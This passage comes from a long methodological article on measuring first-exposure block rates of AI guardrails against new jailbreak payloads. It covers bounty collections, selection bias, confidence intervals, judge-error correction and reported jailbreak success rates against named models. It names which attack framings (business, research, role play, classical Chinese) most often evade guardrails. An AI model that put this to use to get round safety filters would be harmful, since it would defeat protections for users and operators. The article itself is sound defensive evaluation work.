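| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard still falls by 53 to 62 points after the correction. LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to lose 26 points, but it flagged about the same low share of harmful prompts in both sets. Young's statement that all the models got substantially worse on unseen prompts is therefore too strong.

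Granite-Guardian's small gap is also hard to interpret. It flagged 49.9 percent of all harmful prompts, yet Young reports in the error analysis that it allowed only 12.5 percent. For the remaining 38 percent or so, Young's program presumably could not classify the guardrail's reply as either a refusal or an approval. In 11.1 percent of all cases, the guardrail began to answer the prompt instead of classifying it. An application that blocks a message whenever its guardrail gives no clear verdict would have a much higher block rate than one that lets such messages through.

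### Separating novelty from the kind of attack

Even the corrected gap for Qwen3Guard combines the effect of new prompts with the effect of different framings. More than half of Young's new prompts present the request as business (28 prompts) or research (47), while the public sets consist mainly of role play, attempts to override the model's instructions and openly harmful requests. The guardrails may have failed because business and research framings are hard to recognise, even in old prompts. Together they got 96.8 percent of the business prompts wrong, which suggests that the framing mattered a great deal. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a 2024 comparison of 18 defences, likewise found that performance varied strongly with the style of jailbreak.

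A tester can separate the two by using both old and fresh prompts for each framing. The block rates in this table are invented.

| Framing | Known payloads | Fresh payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 90% | 82% |
| Business | 45% | 40% |

Here novelty accounts for a drop of five to eight points, and the business framing accounts for a drop of more than 40. A tester who compared only known role plays with new business prompts would find a gap of 50 points and might attribute all of it to novelty. Young's study has no old business prompts for comparison, so it can't show how large each effect was.

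Some of the new prompts may not have been harmful. Young's printed examples include an apprentice locksmith who asks how lockpicking works and a bereaved customer who asks a shop to accept a late return. The labellers agreed closely with one another, but that doesn't show that the guardrails' makers meant to block such requests. A shop may want its assistant to refuse late returns, but it would normally say so in the system prompt. Young acknowledges that prompts written for the study may favour styles expected to succeed, and that the gap doesn't prove contamination.

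A bank that writes its own prompts can avoid most of these problems. The writers should work from the list of prohibited help, use techniques in roughly the proportions the bank expects from attackers, and write a harmless counterpart for each prompt. They shouldn't try drafts on the assistant first, because they would tend to keep the ones that work. The bank should send the finished prompts to the whole application, which Young didn't do.

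A prompt also stops being new once the guardrail's maker has seen it in a publication or in its own logs, so a bank that repeats the test next year will need new prompts.

### Drawing on bounties and researchers' submissions

Outside researchers often devise attacks that a bank's staff would not think of, and 0DIN has collected many of them. A tester can buy access to such a collection, keep only the reports that are newer than the application's last update, check that none of the application's suppliers had seen them, and send each attack to the assistant once. If a report demonstrates a technique on a request unrelated to banking, the tester first has to apply the technique to a request that the bank prohibits.

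A bounty programme's rules determine which payloads it collects. *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark* (Figueroa, 2025) reports that, in July 2025, the 0DIN programme ran every submission against all the models it covered and paid only if at least one of them scored 70 percent or more on the test of harm. The collection therefore consists of successful attacks, but some may have worked only against the weakest model.

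By July 2026 the collection had grown considerably. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* reported an average attack success rate of 18.0 percent across 22 models, using 1,697 different probes. Meta's Llama 4 Scout failed on 62 percent of the probes it received and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 36 percent. 0DIN reports flaws to vendors, so the models' makers have had a chance to train against many of the probes, and the 18.0 percent average can't be treated as the failure rate on new jailbreaks. Scout received 1,385 probes and GPT-5.6 received 1,697, so their rates come from different sets of probes.

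Figueroa's article unintentionally shows how much the choice of payloads matters. It lists 82 effective jailbreaks against Claude Sonnet 3.7, out of more than 450 active 0DIN probes. It also cites a test by the company Holistic AI in which the same model blocked all 37 attempts. Both results can be correct because the tests used different selections of attacks.

AMTSO's *Sample Selection for Testing* (2018) advises testers to use samples that are fresh, diverse and common in the real world, and to collect them independently of security vendors. Bounty submissions do well on freshness and diversity if the tester gets them early. They may not be common, because researchers are paid for originality, while ordinary fraudsters may copy whatever works. 0DIN also sells its scanner to companies that want to test their models, so it isn't fully independent of the market.

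### How selection changes the block rate

People rarely publish jailbreaks that failed, so most available payloads have already gotten past at least one system. The block rate depends on which system that was.

Suppose attackers write 1,000 new payloads in a year. The bank sends every one to a frozen copy of its assistant, which fails to stop 24. Of the 1,000 payloads, 100 work on some public model, including 20 of the 24 that the assistant failed to stop.

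| Payloads in the test | Number | Blocked by the assistant | Block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that attackers wrote | 1,000 | 976 | 97.6% |
| Those that worked on a public model | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Those that attackers found by breaking the assistant | 24 | 0 | 0% |

All three rates describe the same assistant. One is zero because its group includes only payloads that got through. A bank that tests only with payloads from its own incident reports will always get zero, however good its defences are. Such a set is still useful for checking that the fixes work.

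If researchers found the payloads on another system, the test measures transfer, which is how often attacks that work on one system also work on another. CAISI found that attacks on robust models transfer particularly well to weaker ones, so the tester should record which system each payload broke. Transfer also depends on how similar the two systems are. If the bank's assistant runs on the same model the researchers broke, only its filters and instructions are left to stop the attack.

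The 97.6 percent rate is the better one to use if the bank wants to know how it fares against everything attackers try, including many clumsy attempts that would fail against almost any model. The 80 percent rate may be closer to what the bank will see from people who copy proven methods. To estimate the higher rate from a bounty, the tester needs the failed submissions as well as the successful ones. 0DIN rejects 82 percent of submissions, some presumably because they are duplicates or out of scope, but others probably because every model refused them. A bank that runs its own bounty can log every submission and score each new payload's first try, whether or not it earns a reward.

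The assistant's logs have the opposite bias, because the filter leaves a record when it stops a payload, but a successful payload may go unnoticed. The bank counted 40 blocks and ten successes in its quarter. If another six payloads got through unnoticed, the real block rate was 40 out of 56, or 71 percent. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is a slow way to find them. If there were 100,000 such conversations, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 6 percent chance of including even one of the six. The bank will do better to run a second, differently built detector over the stored conversations and have staff read whatever it flags.

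### Estimating what the sample misses

No collection contains every kind of attack, but a sample holds some evidence about what is missing from it. Suppose the bank sorts its 50 payloads into families and finds that 12 of them are the only member of their family. (It needs a finer list than the seven families in *Guarding the Guardrails*, which couldn't produce 12 such cases.) The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next payload belongs to a family not yet in the sample at about

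P(unseen family) ≈ n₁ / n = 12 / 50 = 24 percent,

where *n* is the number of payloads and *n*₁ the number whose family appears exactly once.

Suppose any one of the 50 payloads had arrived last. Its family would have been new only if no other payload in the sample belonged to it. That is true of 12 payloads, so a randomly chosen last arrival would have come from a new family in 12 cases out of 50. The next payload should have about the same chance of coming from a new family, provided that it is drawn from the same mixture of attacks.

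An "unseen" family is one that doesn't appear in the sample, though it may be years old and the guardrail may have trained on it. The 24 percent means that if the bank's engineers wrote fixes for every family in the sample, about a quarter of the next payloads would belong to families they hadn't considered. It isn't the share of future payloads on which the assistant would fail.

The same argument gives a rough block rate for those families, using the 12 single payloads to represent attacks whose family is otherwise absent. If the assistant blocked 6 of these 12 and 34 of the other 38, its overall rate is still 80 percent, but the estimate for unseen families is 50 percent, compared with 89 percent for the rest. The 50 percent estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 payloads, but it gives the bank a better guide to unfamiliar attacks than the overall rate does.

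The tester has to remove near-copies before counting. If attackers reposted five of the 12 single payloads with small changes and the tester counted the copies, only seven of 55 payloads would be alone in their family, and the estimate would fall to 13 percent even though the variety of attacks had not changed. The choice of list also affects the estimate, because a finer list splits families and produces more single payloads.

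The estimate applies only to the source of the sample. If the bank took all 50 payloads from one bounty, 24 percent is the chance that the next submission to that bounty belongs to an unseen family. It doesn't account for families that the bounty's researchers never submit. Attackers may also abandon the families that the assistant blocks and look for others, which would make the chance of meeting an unseen family higher than 24 percent.

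## Calculating the block rate and its uncertainty

Once the bank's tester has a verdict for every new payload, the calculation is short. Let *n* be the number of new payloads, and let *xᵢ* be 1 if the application blocked payload *i* at its first exposure and 0 if it didn't. The first-exposure block rate is

B = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

The bank's block rate is 40 / 50 = 80 percent. This figure is exact for the past quarter if the log missed nothing. It is uncertain as a prediction of how the same assistant would handle other new payloads, which is usually what people want to know. The rate also depends on what the tester counts and how much weight each item gets.

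### Units and weights

If every payload counts equally, the technique that attackers vary most has the most influence on the block rate. Xu and colleagues compared 34 published attacks and rated ten of them as able to produce more than 100 variants of a single harmful request.

Suppose 20 of the 50 payloads each use a different technique, and the assistant blocks 16 of those 20. The other 30 are all variants of one further technique.

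| Variants of the prolific technique that the assistant blocks | Rate if each payload counts equally | Rate if each technique counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 92% | 81% |
| 15 of 30 | 62% | 79% |
| 0 of 30 | 32% | 76% |

To calculate the technique rate, the tester finds the share of payloads blocked within each technique and averages those shares. The same method works for families. One technique can move the payload rate by 60 points but the technique rate by only five. The payload rate estimates how many arriving payloads the assistant will stop, while the technique rate shows how broad its defences are. An operator should publish the payload rate, because it matches the definition, with the technique rate beside it.

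Sometimes the test set doesn't match the attacks that the operator expects, for example because the payloads came from a bounty. The tester can then give payload *i* a weight *wᵢ*:

B = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The choice of weights affects the block rate when techniques differ in strength. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, the average share of unsafe replies ranged from 12.0 percent for the weakest category of attack to 35.7 percent for the role play and templates category. If all traffic came from those two categories, the systems would reply safely 69 percent of the time when four fifths of it was role play and templates, and 83 percent of the time when one fifth was.

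Weights can also reflect how harmful each payload is. Suppose five of the bank's 50 payloads seek something severely harmful, and the assistant blocks two of them and 38 of the other 45. If each severe payload counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, the block rate falls from 80 to 61 percent. The weighted rate is also less certain because it depends heavily on five payloads. A common approximation for the effective number of payloads is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives about 17 instead of 50. Reporting the severe payloads separately is clearer, since readers may disagree about the factor of ten.

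### Payloads that the assistant blocks only sometimes

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that repeated tries can change the result for many requests. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. With one answer per request, their strictest automatic judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, it found at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers checked informally and put the share at about 42 percent.

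Only the first result for each payload counts towards the first-exposure block rate. However, if the bank can repeat the payloads on a frozen copy of the assistant, it can replace each 0 or 1 with the share of runs in which the assistant blocked that payload. The average of these shares estimates the same expected rate with less noise.

The gain from repeated runs is limited, though. Suppose the assistant blocks 33 of the 50 payloads in all ten runs and blocks the other 17 in 61 of their 170 runs, for an average of 391 out of 500, or 78 percent. The standard error measures how much this estimate would typically vary between samples. If those 17 payloads are all equally likely to get through, it falls from 5.8 percentage points with one run per payload to 4.5 with ten. Even an unlimited number of runs would only lower it to 4.3, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which payloads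 happened to arrive. A bank that can do 500 runs learns more about its block rate from 500 different payloads than from 50 payloads sent ten times each.

### The interval for 40 out of 50

A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range of true block rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain the true rate. The simplest method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the measured rate, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It clearly fails when an application blocks all 50 payloads, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval has no width.

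The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For each possible true rate *b*, it asks whether the observed rate *p* lies within *z* standard errors of *b*, where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence and the standard error is √(b(1 − b)/n). Solving for the highest and lowest values of *b* that pass gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the centre is 77.9 percent and the margin is 10.9 points, so the interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent. The bank can't rule out that its assistant would let through a third of new payloads in the long run. Smaller groups give wider intervals. The assistant blocked one of the five payloads that used new techniques, which gives an interval from 4 to 62 percent.

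The same reasoning gives the number of payloads needed to show that a rate is above some level *b₀*:

n = z² × b₀(1 − b₀) / (p − b₀)².

If the assistant blocks 90 percent and the bank wants the lower bound to reach 80 percent, *n* is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 60 payloads. If it blocks 85 percent, the bank needs about 250.

These numbers hold only if the observed block rate is as high as hoped. An assistant with a true rate of 90 percent will score below 90 in roughly half of all tests, and the lower bound from a test of 60 payloads would then usually fall short of 80 percent. For a four-in-five chance that the lower bound reaches 80 percent, the bank needs roughly 110 independent payloads.

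### Payloads from the same family

The Wilson interval assumes that each payload's outcome is independent of the others. But an assistant that blocks one encoded payload will probably block similar ones, so the fifth payload in a family of similar payloads adds less information than the first. The intraclass correlation *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a family are. It is 0 if payloads in the same family are no more likely to share an outcome than payloads in different families, and 1 if all payloads in a family have the same outcome. For families of *m* payloads, this correlation multiplies the variance of the block rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of payloads *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

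Suppose the 50 payloads come from ten families of five and ρ is 0.4. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, so the effective sample size is 50 / 2.6, or about 19 payloads.

| Correlation within families | Effective sample | 95% interval for a rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 67–89% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 62–91% |
| 0.4 | 19 | 58–92% |
| 0.74 | 13 | 52–94% |

The highest value comes from a real test of mathematics, not jailbreaks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 between school problems generated from the same template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation was only about 0.03 for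 coding tasks from the same software project, so a value from another field can't be used for the bank.

The bank can't reliably estimate the correlation from ten families either. When Qiu resampled whole templates from the ten-template tests, the intervals contained the true score only 85 percent of the time. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of a design effect estimated from separate data raised coverage to 93 percent. Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from earlier results, or from a pilot with at least 15 sources. The bank could use results from past quarters. Until it has enough of them, it should show the interval for several correlations, as in the table. The effective-sample method is also an approximation. In the clustered simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, only a Bayesian model of the clusters achieved the right coverage at every sample size.

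Because of the correlation within families, collecting new families also increases the effective sample more than adding payloads to existing ones. If the bank adds five more payloads to each of its ten families, it has 100 payloads but an effective sample of only 22. If it instead adds ten new families of five, it still has 100 payloads, but the effective sample is 38. For a 90 percent block rate to have a lower bound of 80 percent, the bank would need about 160 payloads from 32 families.

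### Correcting for an imperfect judge

So far, the verdicts have been correct. A judge that makes mistakes shifts the rate in a predictable way if the tester knows how often it makes them. Let *t* be the judge's true-block rate, the share of real blocks that it marks as blocks. Let *f* be its false-block rate, the share of the application's failures that it wrongly marks as blocks. The observed rate combines the two:

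observed rate = t × B + f × (1 − B).

Solving for *B* gives

B = (observed rate − f) / (t − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. If a judge with a true-block rate of 95 percent and a false-block rate of 10 percent labels 80 percent of payloads as blocked, the corrected block rate is (0.80 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 82 percent. Out of 1,000 payloads, the application blocked about 824. The judge correctly counted about 782 of those and wrongly counted about 18 failures as blocks, for a total of 800.

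The correction removes bias but adds uncertainty. Applying it to both ends widens the bank's interval from 67 to 89 percent to 67 to 93 percent, even assuming that *t* and *f* are exactly right, which they rarely are. If the false-block rate of 10 percent was estimated from one mistake in ten human-checked failures, its interval runs from 2 to 40 percent, and the corrected block rate could be between 73 and 84 percent before allowing for the small number of payloads. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *t* and *f* are close together. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of product recommendations, three of four corrected rates fell below zero on one dataset because one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three labels.

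The judge's error rates also have to be measured on replies like those in the benchmark. When checked, the judge used by Maple and colleagues marked 16.4 percent of harmful replies as safe and 37.9 percent of safe replies as harmful. In the benchmark, it rated 81.35 percent of the replies to attacks as safe. The formula then puts the true share of safe replies at 142 percent, which is impossible. A judge with those error rates would have flagged at least 37.9 percent of any set of replies, but this one flagged only 18.65 percent. Its false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower in the benchmark than on the replies used to check it. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

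It is sensible to publish the raw rate first and the corrected rate as a check. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, does this and also restricts the corrected rate to between 0 and 1.

The formula doesn't apply when an attack counts as successful if any of many replies is harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 200 harmless replies 87 percent of the time. An adapting attacker with 200 attempts could appear to succeed on most requests without getting a single harmful reply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. The bank can also have people read the flagged replies.

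### When nothing gets through

If an application blocks all *n* payloads, its failure rate is probably low but not necessarily zero. When the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. After 50 blocks in 50 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 6 percent, and lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 300 trials without a failure. These bounds are one-sided. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses a two-sided version, which puts 2.5 percent in each tail and gives about 3.7/n, or roughly 7 percent for 50 trials. If the 50 payloads came from ten families whose members always had the same outcome, there would in effect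 be only ten trials, and the one-sided bound would rise to 26 percent.

The bound applies to payloads from the same source and in the same proportions as the test sample. Suppose a technique that always works accounts for 1 percent of what attackers send, and the application blocks everything else. A random sample of 50 payloads has about a 60 percent chance of missing that technique. The bound of 6 percent is still correct for that traffic, because the true failure rate is 1 percent. But once attackers learn which technique works, they can all use it, and the failure rate could approach 100 percent without any change to the application.

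### Comparing two products or two quarters

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the test measures those quantities accurately.

One of its examples fails the first condition. A study reported a success rate of 89 percent for a method that varies a model's sampling settings, and 31 percent for an older method that optimises the end of the prompt. But the new method had 392 tries at each request and the older one had only one. A method with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. In a related experiment, the researchers sent plain harmful prompts to Llama 2-7B up to 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and 83 percent of the prompts succeeded at least once. Another study had reported about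 88 percent for its best jailbreak method on the same model, also with roughly 50 tries, but with a different judge.

How tries are allocated can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites the request had a 64 percent success rate with five parallel searches, while a fictional-scenario attack had a 32 percent success rate with one try. When they cut the rewriting attack to one search and gave the scenario attack five tries, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16 percent and the scenario attack's rose to 66 percent.

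The second condition fails if the judge's error rates differ between the systems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives a hypothetical case in which half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's replies correctly. The attack success rates calculated from its verdicts are nevertheless 46 percent and 60 percent. A tester should therefore check the judge separately on replies from each system.

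The fairest way to compare two products is to send both the same payloads and look at the ones that only one product blocks. Payloads that both block or both miss don't show which is better. If the products were equally good, each remaining payload would be equally likely to have been blocked by either one. McNemar's test uses this to work out how easily chance could produce a difference such as product A blocking 40 of 50 payloads and product B blocking 46.

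| Payloads only A blocks | Payloads only B blocks | Chance of so uneven a split if A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% |

The totals are 40 and 46 in both rows, but the evidence for B is stronger in the first row. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 8 percent for either row. Young used a large-sample version of McNemar's test to compare guardrails, but with so few differences here, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Young also lowered the significance cut-off from 5 to 0.11 percent, because ten guardrails form 45 pairs and some pairs would appear to differ by chance.

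Families matter here too. If all six payloads that only B blocks use the same technique, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies the design effect to such differences on a general knowledge test. The typical correlation within a subject was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, it nearly doubled the number of questions needed. For one pair of models, the number needed rose by a factor of 31.5.

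The bank should also compare the two products at the same false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked. In Young's study, some versions of LlamaGuard allowed 97 to 99 percent of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8 percent of harmful ones, and a stricter threshold might have caught more. The bank can set each product's threshold so that it blocks 1 percent of the same sample of legitimate requests, then send the new payloads. If a vendor doesn't let the bank set the threshold, the bank should call a product better only if it blocks more payloads without a higher false positive rate.

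Two quarters are harder to compare, because last quarter's payloads are no longer new. If the assistant blocks 40 of 50 payloads one quarter and 44 of 50 the next, the defences may have improved or the attacks may have got easier to block. Maple and colleagues make the same point about their benchmark. Jailbreaks reduced the share of safe replies by 19.8 percentage points in an early edition and by 7.57 in the latest, but the systems, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed.

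To separate better defences from easier payloads, the tester can keep a frozen copy of last quarter's assistant and send it this quarter's new payloads as well. The payloads are new to both versions, so the tester can pair the two results for each payload. For example, if the assistant blocked 40 of 50 payloads last quarter and 44 of 50 this quarter, and the frozen copy blocks 43 of this quarter's 50, then three of the four extra blocks came from easier payloads and one from better defences.

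### A reporting template

Nguyen and colleagues list the minimum information another researcher would need to check a reported success rate, including the definition of success, the number of tries, the system's settings and how the judge was checked. The template below adapts that list to first exposure and is filled in with the bank's invented results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Website assistant; versions and settings logged for each payload |
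| Payloads | 50 from one quarter's traffic, new to all suppliers; near-copies merged |
| What counts as a block | No prohibited help reached the user; policy version attached |
| Counting rule | First try only, equal weight for each payload |
| Block rate | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| By level of novelty | Variants 28 of 30, combinations 11 of 15, new techniques 1 of 5 |
| 95% interval | 67–89% if independent; 58–92% for ten families with a correlation of 0.4 |
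| Judge | Two people, with a third for disagreements; no correction |
| False positives | 10 of 1,000 legitimate requests (1%; interval 0.5–1.8%) |
| Blocked on all ten tries | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Withheld from an adapting attacker | 7 of 20 requests (35%), up to 200 attempts each |
| Left out | Payloads of unconfirmed novelty, with their results listed separately |

The bank should also keep the verdict on each payload, because nobody can run a paired test from the totals alone.

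## Do new payloads matter more than known ones?

Measuring the first-exposure block rate takes far more work than running a published set of jailbreaks. The tester has to find new payloads, check their dates and read the replies, and may end up with only 50 results and a wide confidence interval. That work is worthwhile only if an operator learns something important from it that they couldn't learn from known payloads.

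### The argument for new payloads

The case for putting new payloads first has four premises:

1. Developers can train a filter on known payloads or write rules for them, so scores on known payloads overstate how well an application is protected.
2. Capable attackers use payloads that defenders don't yet know.
3. Most harm happens during the exposure window, which is the time between a payload's first use against an application and the fix that stops it.
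4. Performance on known payloads doesn't predict performance on new ones.

The argument depends most on the claim about prediction. If results on known payloads reliably predicted results on new ones, an operator could run only the cheaper test on known payloads, even if every attacker used new ones. The claims about attackers and harm affect how much an operator should be willing to spend on testing new payloads.

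### Inflated scores on known payloads

Timm and colleagues, who tested AI safeguards for the nonprofit FAR.AI, expect a jailbreak copied word for word from a public source to work less well than a new one, because providers patch against texts that circulate widely. They take the method from public sources and write the payload themselves. They don't report how large the difference is, but Young's study is consistent with their expectation. Its most accurate guardrail flagged about 90 percent of the harmful public prompts and roughly a third of the harmful new ones.

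Ming and colleagues provide another rough check. For each of three disguises, they built one test set from a published attack and another from Sangfor customers' live traffic. The table shows how Qwen3Guard-8B, a guardrail from another company, scored out of 100 on a measure that combines missed threats and false alarms.

| Disguise | Published attack | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 97 | 86 |
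| Mathematical notation | 91 | 78 |
| Classical Chinese | 61 | 93 |

The guardrail did better on the published versions of two disguises, which fits the premise, but much worse on the published version of the third. The sets contain different requests, so they differ in more than novelty, but a score on published attacks can apparently be too low as well as too high. Developers can inflate the score by training on those attacks, but they may not have trained on them, and a published attack may be stronger than what most attackers send.

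### Who uses new payloads

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reports that expert testers broke every system they tried. Some models improved over six months, and the time needed to break them rose from ten minutes to seven hours. Skilled people can make new payloads, but they don't always need to. An attacker who can get an answer with text copied from a forum has no reason to spend seven hours writing a new payload. The claim that capable attackers use new payloads is therefore most plausible for applications that already block the known ones.

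Payloads that work also spread. Swanda and colleagues want defenders to respond before an attack becomes common enough to affect a large share of users. By the time many people are copying a payload, the defender may well know about it, although the people who discovered it used it when it was new.

Whether most successful attacks use new or known payloads therefore depends on how many attempts use each kind. Suppose an application receives 1,000 attempts in a quarter and blocks 98 percent of those with known payloads and 80 percent of those with new ones.

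| Attempts with new payloads | Successes with known payloads | Successes with new payloads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 18 | 20 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

In the middle row, raising the block rate for new payloads from 80 to 90 percent would prevent ten successful attacks. Raising the rate for known payloads from 98 to 99 percent would prevent nine. If the application blocked only 90 percent of known payloads, they would account for 90 of the 110 successful attacks, and the operator should work on them first.

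An operator can estimate what share of the payloads it receives are new by comparing the attacks in its logs with a collection of known payloads. The estimate will probably be too low, because a filter is more likely to miss new payloads and leave no record of them.

### How well known payloads predict results on new ones

Ming and colleagues also tested eight freely available guardrails on six public benchmarks, which cover general screening as well as jailbreaks. Comparing each guardrail's average score on these benchmarks with its average on the live traffic with the three disguises is a direct but small test of whether the first predicts the second.

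| Guardrail | Six public benchmarks | Three disguises in live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38 | 25 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70 | 40 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 73 | 60 |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 83 | 78 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 85 | 80 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 86 | 86 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-0.6B | 87 | 69 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88 | 85 |

The guardrails rank in a similar order in both columns. The rank correlation is 0.81, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. But most of the agreement comes from the three weakest products. Among the five that average above 80 on the public benchmarks, the correlation is only 0.2, and the second-best of them on the benchmarks is the worst on live traffic.

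Five guardrails are too few for a firm conclusion. Language also explains part of the pattern, because ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard work mainly in English and much of the traffic was Chinese. The live prompts were new to Sangfor's guardrail but not necessarily to the others. Still, the table suggests that public benchmarks are enough to rule out a weak guardrail but not to choose between strong ones, so the premise that known payloads predict nothing about new ones is overstated.

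Detection rates can also differ widely between public sets. In *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 97 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench but only 31 percent of those in JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people posted online. An operator who had looked only at the HarmBench result would have greatly overestimated how well the model detects the prompts in JailbreakHub.

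Another way to test the premise is to see whether a guardrail that improves on known threats also improves on new ones. Sangfor retrained its guardrail six times in 2026, adding one threat each time, starting with classical Chinese. For each of the other five threats, Ming and colleagues report its score before any retraining, just before it was trained on that threat, and just after.

| Threat, in order of training | Original version | Just before | Just after |
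|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about territory | 22 | 25 | 99 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61 | 70 | 99 |
| Help with gambling | 52 | 60 | 99 |
| Role play | 84 | 87 | 98 |
| Mathematical notation | 58 | 69 | 97 |

Training on earlier threats raised the score on each later one by 3 to 11 points. Training on the threat itself then raised it by another 11 to 74 points. An operator who saw only the last column would think the guardrail had become excellent, when it had improved only modestly at handling the next new threat.

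Training on a wider variety of attacks seems to help more. Qi and colleagues trained a guardrail against an automated attacker with a growing pool of strategies, and tested it on families of attack withheld from training. These attacks got past the guardrail 54 percent of the time when the pool held 50 strategies and 26 percent of the time when it held 200. Further training with the pool fixed at 50 lowered the rate only to 49 percent, so variety mattered much more than the amount of training.

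The automated attacker normally revises its prompts after a failure, so these are probably not first-exposure rates. But the fall from 54 to 26 percent is large enough to show that work on known attacks can improve protection against unfamiliar ones. It also suggests that an operator with no access to new payloads should test known attacks from many families rather than many payloads from a few.

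### Known techniques still work

One objection to the argument is that known attacks are a more basic problem. If applications still fail against them, operators should deal with them before worrying about attacks nobody has seen.

FAR.AI's test supports this objection for some of the most advanced models. In the week of 13 July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four models with combinations of their 67 building blocks, which come mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. They used 1,000 variants that software assembled at random and 500 that experts helped to compose. The requests were for help with attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one domain.

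| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

More than three quarters of the expert-guided variants were universal against Grok 4.5, and almost half were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attackers didn't need much sophistication, since every variant was fixed in advance and the experts didn't tailor theirs to any particular model. The expert-guided variants also seem to have exploited much the same weaknesses as the random search, because the combinations of model and domain ranked in almost the same order under both methods.

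The zeros are encouraging, but they don't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol block every known technique. With no successes in 1,000 random trials, the true share of universal jailbreaks could be about 0.3 percent. The building blocks allow more than 100 million variants, so if the search sampled them evenly, as many as 300,000 could work. A jailbreak that worked on half the requests in a domain wouldn't have counted, nor would a narrow bypass like the one Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 a month earlier. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often more powerful.

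Still, the same publicly known techniques gave very different results on different models. Timm and colleagues say that developers could prevent the failures with publicly described methods that competitors already use, such as independent filters on inputs, outputs and the model's reasoning. So for at least two of the four models, the developer could have done much more to defend against known techniques.

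This evidence is a weaker objection to first-exposure testing than it seems, because the testers used known techniques but wrote new texts and combined methods in new ways. Most of their payloads would count as new variants or combinations in the bank's record. A test on copied payloads might have missed many of these failures, since providers patch exact texts. The result therefore shows that operators should test known techniques with new payloads, which a first-exposure test does.

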